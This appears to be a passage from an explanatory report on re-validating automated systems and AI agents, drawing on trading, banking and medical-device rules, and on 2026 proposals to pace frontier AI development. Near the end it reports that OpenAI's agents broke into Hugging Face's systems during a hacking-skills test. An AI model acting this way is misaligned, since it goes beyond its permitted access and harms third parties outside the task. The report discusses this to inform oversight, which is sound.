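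The definition is very broad, since almost any modification *may* alter behaviour. A firm that applied it literally would retest constantly, and its staff would have a strong incentive to call changes minor. A narrow definition saves time but lets more faults through. The relevant risk is the harm a change could do, which need not depend on how much code it involves. Knight Capital moved a counter in its code, a tiny change that later proved very costly.

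ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm tests an algorithm only when its order size rises by 5 per cent or more. After ten increases of 4 per cent, the orders are 48 per cent larger and the firm has tested none of the increases. The firm can prevent this by comparing each new setting with the last one it validated instead of the previous one. The second increase would then trigger a test, because it takes the total increase to just over 8 per cent.

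To act on a trigger, a company also needs an inventory of the systems it uses. For each AI agent, the inventory would list the model version, instructions, tools, data sources, permissions, owner and last validation date. If a supplier replaces a model, the company can find every agent that uses it. Without the inventory, it may retest a refund agent but forget a sales agent that runs on the same model.

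Finally, the organisation has to catch material changes that somebody has wrongly called minor. It can ask someone outside the team to reclassify a random sample of the changes labelled minor. As in an audit of decisions, if one in ten of these is really material, 29 checks will probably find at least one. Sampling finds only changes that staff recorded, so the organisation also has to compare the software and settings actually running with the versions in its records.

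### Yearly self-assessment at trading firms

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading requires re-validation both on a fixed schedule and when certain events occur, and the UK version does the same. Once a year, a firm must assess and validate its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, along with its governance, its plans for disruption and its overall compliance with the law. The risk management function writes the validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies found.

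Between these yearly reviews, someone appointed by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. Someone with similar authority must review any material change before the firm puts it into use, and larger changes require a more thorough review. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. It must also check that its algorithms still work with a trading venue after a material change to the venue's systems.

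As part of the yearly assessment, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months. If peak traffic grows by 6 per cent a month, it will double by the next test, using up that margin. The test checks capacity more than correctness, so it would probably have missed Knight's fault.

ESMA expects firms to go through the regulation article by article, give clear reasons for their conclusion and consider any use of AI. This helps supervisors spot gaps, but a firm can still overlook a missing control, as Knight did before it certified its compliance. Internal auditors can reduce this risk by choosing a few plausible failures and checking which control would stop each one.

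### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows how well periodic re-validation works in practice. The UK regulator examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and met the firms.

The firms released new algorithms slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. When firms took an established algorithm to a new market, many reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one, even if it had worked elsewhere for years. All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before those orders reached the market.

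Most firms also had the records and definitions needed for triggered testing. They kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and many recorded each one's intended behaviour, owner and approved operators. Most clearly defined what counted as a material change. Some had a process for finding material changes that staff had missed, while others required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Requiring approval for every change avoids arguments about which ones are material, but it could become a formality if the manager has hundreds to approve.

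Most of the weaknesses were in keeping these arrangements current. Some firms had outdated policies or unclear procedures for testing and releasing algorithms. Some had not clearly documented what counted as a material change, or gave their boards no information about releases. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of the regulation, such as outsourced technology and training for compliance staff. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them.

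Testing also varied in quality. Some firms quickly added new episodes of market stress to their simulations, while others used simple tests that covered few market conditions. A yearly test is of little use if it repeats the same scenarios while the market changes.

The FCA reviewed only ten firms, too few to show how common each weakness is across the industry, and it mostly reports that "some" or "most" of them did something. It judged procedures and did not measure whether firms with better procedures had fewer costly faults. Still, these were specialist firms that had been subject to the rules for years and risked their own money. If some of them had no documented definition of a material change, a retailer or benefits office with its first AI agent is unlikely to have one.

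### How US bank guidance changed in 2026

American banks have long validated the models they use to estimate credit losses, detect money laundering and set prices. From 2011 their main reference was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It called on banks to review each model at least once a year to check whether the model still worked as intended and whether the existing validation was enough.

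In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance with a version that sets no fixed interval for validation. Under the Federal Reserve's text, the timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Validation usually comes before first use and has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the design and assumptions make sense, compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor whether the model keeps performing as expected. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

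Without a fixed yearly review, a bank can spend less time on a stable model that matters little and test a fast-changing one every month. But a fixed date helps reviewers resist managers who would rather postpone the work, and a flexible schedule needs somebody with the authority to insist that reviews happen. The guidance gives that person limited help, because it is not enforceable and a bank faces no criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

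The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year either.

The definition of a model matters more for automated decisions, because it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Dividing a year's pay by 26, as Robodebt did, would probably fall outside it. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them new and rapidly evolving, so banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this gap. The exclusion may spare banks from rules that soon become obsolete, but rapid change is also a reason to test these systems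 more often.

The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. Examiners are to consider what would happen if a system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better basis for ranking systems for re-validation than technical complexity, and they would bring a calculation like Robodebt's back into scope.

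However, the OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It therefore does not oblige a bank to retest an agent at any set interval. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents that examiners may use.

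### Approving changes before they happen

US medical regulation offers a way to make frequent updates to a system without waiting for a new approval each time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. For devices that use AI, a manufacturer can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects.

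If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require an application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer still has to validate every update, but the FDA reviews the test method and the product in advance, so its review no longer delays each update.

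The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund agent. The plan might let staff install a new version of the model if it makes errors on no more than 1 per cent of 1,000 past complaints, then handles 5 per cent of live refunds for two days without trouble. A higher refund limit or a new payment tool would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. The refund agent would have passed a test built from old complaints and old catalogue entries on the night the new catalogue format made a fifth of its refunds wrong. The retailer would have to include current data in the test and rerun it when the catalogue changed, even if the model had not changed. The plan also has to describe changes in advance. A device manufacturer can do this for its own product, but a retailer that rents a model from an AI company cannot know what the next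 version will be like. The retailer can only decide beforehand how to test the new version and what result would be good enough.

### When models arrive faster than results

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google had released four models in seven weeks that autumn. At that pace, Google would release about 30 a year. A company that adopted each one but validated its agent only once a year would use about 30 untested models between checks. Few companies need every release, and a company can often keep using a version it has tested until the supplier withdraws it.

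Whether retesting can keep up depends mainly on how long it takes to check each decision. At three minutes per refund, the retailer can check 300 refunds in 15 staff hours, so 30 validations a year would take 450 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. A benefits office that takes half an hour per case would need 4,500 hours for the same number of checks.

More staff cannot speed up re-validation if the outcomes needed to judge a model arrive late. If an office has to wait 60 days for appeal rulings, Google could release about five more models before the first rulings came in. An office that adopted each release would learn how well a model had performed only after replacing it several times. Expert checks are quicker but give an opinion instead of the actual outcome. When outcomes take this long, an organisation has good reason to change models less often than its supplier releases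 them.

The same calculation applies to outside testers. A team that needed four weeks per model would take 16 weeks to examine Google's four models, more than twice as long as Google took to release them. Two teams would still fall behind, while three could just about keep up. Proposed waiting periods between models would give testers more time.

AI developers have also used triggers for their own safety tests. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities with every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies. Each rule combined a compute threshold with a time limit, so that a slow series of improvements would prompt new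 tests even if it never reached the threshold. But these tests cover risks such as help with weapons, so they don't show whether a new model still applies a retailer's refund rules correctly.

### Testing an agent that can do almost anything

Traditional validation starts with a list of what a system does. A trading algorithm sets the price, size and timing of orders in known markets, so a firm can at least describe what it has to test. Reid and colleagues say that AI agents based on language models differ from such narrower systems in having general-purpose capabilities. An office agent that can read e-mail, write programs and search files can combine these abilities in more ways than any assessor could list.

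Good results on one task are also weak evidence about another. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as "jagged", meaning much better in some areas than in others. Suppose a company's tests cover the kinds of task that make up 90 per cent of an agent's work, and the agent fails 1 per cent of those tasks but 20 per cent of the rest. The tests show a failure rate of 1 per cent, while the true rate is 2.9 per cent. If staff find new uses for the agent and untested tasks grow to 30 per cent of its work, the true rate rises to 6.7 per cent, but the test result stays at 1 per cent.

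A single success on each task is not enough either, because an agent may fail the next time. Reid and colleagues argue that, for many purposes, consistent success over repeated trials matters most. By the same arithmetic as for audits, a company needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time on one kind of task, and it has to start again when the model changes. It can run that many trials for a few important tasks but not for everything the agent might do.

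It is more practical to validate the agent for particular uses and restrict it to those. The trading firms' treatment of new markets is a good precedent. If the retailer wants its refund agent to start negotiating with suppliers, it should review the agent as though it were new, even if it has handled refunds well. It also has to check samples of the agent's work for unapproved tasks, because employees seldom report new uses for a tool.

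Restrictions can also protect the organisation until a test is complete. When a bank urgently needs a model that nobody has validated, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. A company could likewise restrict an agent whose permissions have expired. When the retailer installs a new model, or a year passes without a full test, its software could automatically reduce the agent's limit from 2,000 refunds an hour to 555. The higher limit would return only after the agent passed the test, so if a manager kept postponing it, customers would soon complain about late refunds.

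## Why organisations choose speed, and what slowing down costs

When a retailer cuts its refund agent's limit from 2,000 refunds an hour to 555, staff have more work or customers wait longer that same day. The lower limit helps only when a fault occurs, which may be years later. A manager who has to defend it at a budget meeting therefore has exact figures for the extra work and delays, but can only guess how much money it will save.

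### What two precautions would cost the retailer

If staff take over the 1,445 refunds an hour that the agent may no longer decide, at three minutes each and £15 an hour, the work will cost about £1,080 an hour. If the last fault happened again, the lower limit would reduce the loss by £39,000, from £54,000 to £15,000. The limit therefore covers its cost only if such a fault happens at least once every 36 hours or so.

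Checking 14 random refunds every half hour would protect the retailer about as well. At the same wage, the checks would cost £21 an hour and normally limit the loss to £14,400. They would pay for themselves if a fault occurred at least once every 11 weeks. Managers may therefore be right to reject a slowdown as too expensive, but a control that costs a fiftieth as much could still be worth having.

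The calculation changes when other people bear the loss. Suppose a monthly fault cancels customers' deliveries and does £12,000 of harm an hour, of which the retailer pays a tenth in compensation. The checks cost £15,120 a month and prevent £39,600 of harm, but the retailer would have paid only £3,960 of that, so an owner who looked only at the company's accounts would not pay for the checks.

An operator that bears the whole loss from a fault may still neglect its controls. Knight Capital traded with its own money, yet it did not connect its $2 million position limit to anything that could block an order. Rare losses are easy to ignore. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault each year, a manager who spends nothing on controls has a 73 per cent chance of going three years without one. During those years, that manager's results will look better than a more careful colleague's.

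### The speed race in share trading

Speed can also impose costs on others even when every system works as intended. In share trading, dealers post prices at which they will buy or sell. When the price of a related investment moves, a dealer's posted price is briefly out of date, and the dealer races to cancel it before other traders can trade at it. Economists call the profits from winning this race latency arbitrage.

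*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) studies these races using the London Stock Exchange's record of every message it received and sent. The record includes failed attempts to trade or cancel, so it shows the traders who arrived too late, whom ordinary market data leave out. The data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages.

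A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares.

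The average race was worth only about £2. The races added about 0.5 basis points to the cost of all other trading, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Few private investors would notice this, but a fund that traded £1 billion of shares a year would pay about £50,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from British data, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined.

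Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, while traders outside that group supplied 58 per cent of the offers that the winners took. In the model behind the study, a dealer who chooses to be slow loses every race when its price goes out of date. Each firm therefore has good reason to buy faster equipment, even though the firms as a group gain nothing when they all become faster.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

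One remedy is for exchanges to hold frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them together at a single price. Within the interval, it no longer matters which order arrived first, so traders have to compete on price instead. If an auction took place every tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would help only with news that arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or about one item in 10,000.

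A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. If it delays every message equally, the fastest trader still arrives first. If it delays orders to trade but not cancellations, dealers have time to withdraw an outdated price, but investors who try to trade at a displayed price may find it gone.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a design that ended the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They compared the cost of the races with the average gap between the price investors pay and the market's midpoint, which was just over 3 basis points. The figure is a prediction, since they did not observe an exchange before and after such a change, and it depends on dealers passing their savings on to investors. By 2021, regulators had ruled on several proposed speed bumps but had not broadly agreed on what to do about the races.

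These remedies slow the competition between firms but do not make any firm better at stopping its own faults. At ten auctions a second, Knight's program could have taken part in 27,000 auctions in each stock during the 45 minutes it ran. The remedies do show that a common rule can remove an advantage that no firm could give up alone without falling behind its rivals.

### Adoption ahead of governance

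A survey of more than 500 data professionals by Drexel University's Center for Applied AI and Business Analytics suggests that many organisations have adopted AI agents before they are ready to control them. A Drexel professor, writing in Stuff, reports that 41 per cent of organisations used AI agents in daily operations, not just in trials, but only 27 per cent said their governance was mature enough to monitor and manage these systems effectively.

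If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 14 per cent of organisations, or about a third of those using agents, used them without mature governance. The share is higher if some organisations with mature governance were not using agents.

The article does not describe how Drexel chose the respondents or whether several worked for the same employer. Data professionals probably work for organisations that use more AI than most, so 41 per cent is not a reliable estimate for all businesses. The respondents also judged their own organisations and may have overrated them, as Knight's staff did when they believed that their controls met the rules. The true share with adequate governance could therefore be below 27 per cent.

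The professor also says that after the first gains, organisations often add manual checks and approval steps as agents take on more work. Decisions slow down, employees find ways around the checks, and the benefits shrink. Organisations with stronger governance were much more likely to turn early gains into lasting efficiency and revenue growth. Well-run companies may simply be better at both governance and growth, so this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Still, it suggests that companies which neglect controls at the start may lose some of the speed they hoped to gain.

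### When delay does more harm

Some decisions have to be fast. Banks increasingly let software block suspicious payments before anyone reviews them. Suppose the software flags ten payments, one of them a £1,000 fraud, and wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs £20. Blocking all ten costs £180 and saves £1,000, although nine of the ten blocks are wrong. Blocking is worthwhile as long as more than one flagged payment in 51 is fraudulent.

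A bank could ask a person to review a suspicious payment before deciding whether to block it, but it would have to hold the payment during the review, which for the customer is much the same as a block. If the bank let the payment go, an instant transfer would reach the fraudster within ten seconds. Computer security teams face the same problem when an intruder can move between systems in less than a minute.

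The £20 figure may be far too low for a customer whose card stops working abroad, and the bank does not bear most of that cost. According to the article in Stuff, customers often learn of a block only when a card is declined. The bank can reduce the harm without slowing the automatic decision by telling the customer at once and offering a quick way to reach someone who can lift the block, so that mistakes are reversed sooner.

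Stopping an automated system can also be dangerous. A stopped car is usually safer than a moving one, but driverless taxis that got stuck at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco blocked emergency vehicles. Before installing an automatic halt, an organisation has to know what state the system will stop in and who will move it out of that state.

People also make errors when they do the work manually, such as the missed server at Knight and the mistyped order at Citigroup. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, replacing the automatic classifier with human approval would have made the work slower and less safe. A comparison of fast and slow systems therefore has to include the errors of both.

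Faster automation does not always bring greater benefits. Electronic trading has made shares much cheaper to trade, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Traders were still competing over milliseconds around 2011 and have since moved on to microseconds and even nanoseconds, so investors had most of the savings before trading reached its present speed.

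For each kind of decision, an organisation can ask how much it would lose by waiting another second or minute. A fraud check loses most of its value after ten seconds. A benefits office loses very little by taking a week to investigate a possible overpayment, and the delay gives the person accused time to find their payslips.

### Proposals to slow the whole AI industry

Companies that develop AI are in a similar race. On 28 July 2026, employees of several of them published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (the most advanced models), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The number had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,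 OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The open letter from frontier lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that companies and governments have to prepare these tools in advance, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. For the same reason, Knight needed shutdown guidance before its systems failed.

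Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for AI models to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also limit how quickly AI can help build more powerful AI.

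The main speed limit in Amodei's plan would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop the next one. Amodei is concerned about a loop in which each model helps to produce a better successor sooner. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, models would improve almost twice as much during a month-long safety test as they would without AI's help.

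Requiring researchers to wait before using each new AI model might slow progress less than the length of the wait suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested a 60-day wait for each new model, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The waits delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months in total, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is shorter than the "extra year or two" whose benefits Amodei had written about. The four-month estimate depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reasoning applies to any wait that restricts only the newest model.

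Amodei rejects a complete pause in AI development. He argues that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the technology has great benefits and can be built safely. In his view, slowing down means delayed medical treatments as well as lost revenue.

### How a common rule changes one company's choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows one company's results in an invented example with a single rival, where higher numbers are better.

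| The company's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Do not wait | 4 | 1 |
| Do not wait, and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, the company gains a point by not waiting, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so neither waits and each gets 1 point, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. A penalty of 2 points for breaking the rule makes waiting the better choice, whatever the rival does. But if inspectors catch only half of the violations, the expected penalty falls to 1 point, which cancels the gain from not waiting and leaves the company no reason to obey the rule.

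Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But without a law that binds its rivals, it adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. In the forecasting model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

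In his SiliconANGLE guest column *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim doubts that competitors will restrain themselves for long. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check compliance with their 1972 arms agreement rather than take each other's word. He would rely more on independent verification, which companies can accept while they continue to compete. That makes verification easier to obtain than restraint, but it leaves the first two rows of the table unchanged. Verification changes a company's choice only if customers, courts or regulators act on what the inspectors find.

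### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

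Fixed costs favour large companies. A $5 million assessment would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. They would then have to decide what to do about smaller models, which VandeHei and Allen note can also be dangerous when anyone can download and alter them. The waiting period is less of a problem for small companies, because it would not affect those without a frontier model.

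Like Sacks, Karpf (2026) objected to Anthropic's role. Karpf wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public while proposing to slow the industry down. Delaying every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason for somebody other than the leading company to set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

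In September Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he opposed suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel". He also preferred product liability to an approval system, so that companies would pay for harm their products cause. His concern about cartels is reasonable, since an agreement to delay products can protect profits as easily as the public. A law with outside inspection carries less of this risk than a private agreement. However, his suggestion that each company slow down alone does not address the dilemma in the table.

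Liability would help with losses that fall on other people, because the operator would have to pay for them. It would help less with losses that are late or rare. The patients suing Cigna have to wait years for a trial, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Liability therefore works better for wrong refunds than for the loss of control that Amodei fears.

By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

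### What a slower industry would leave to each company

A company still has to decide how to use the time a waiting period gives it. Amodei says the training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number suggests that the company had a lot of work to do, but it does not show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

The proposed wait would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of their hacking skills, and a company would be expected to run such tests while it waited. OpenAI needed better isolation for its tests, and staff who would stop a test when an alert was hard to explain. A longer gap between models would have given it more time to put these safeguards in place, but someone would still have had to decide to do so.

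The wait would also not slow down agents that businesses already use. It restricts the use of a new model in AI research, so the retailer's agent could go on deciding 2,000 refunds an hour. The retailer may face pressure from competitors that pay refunds instantly, but random checks do not delay the customer. It can spend the £21 an hour without waiting for its competitors or Congress to act.
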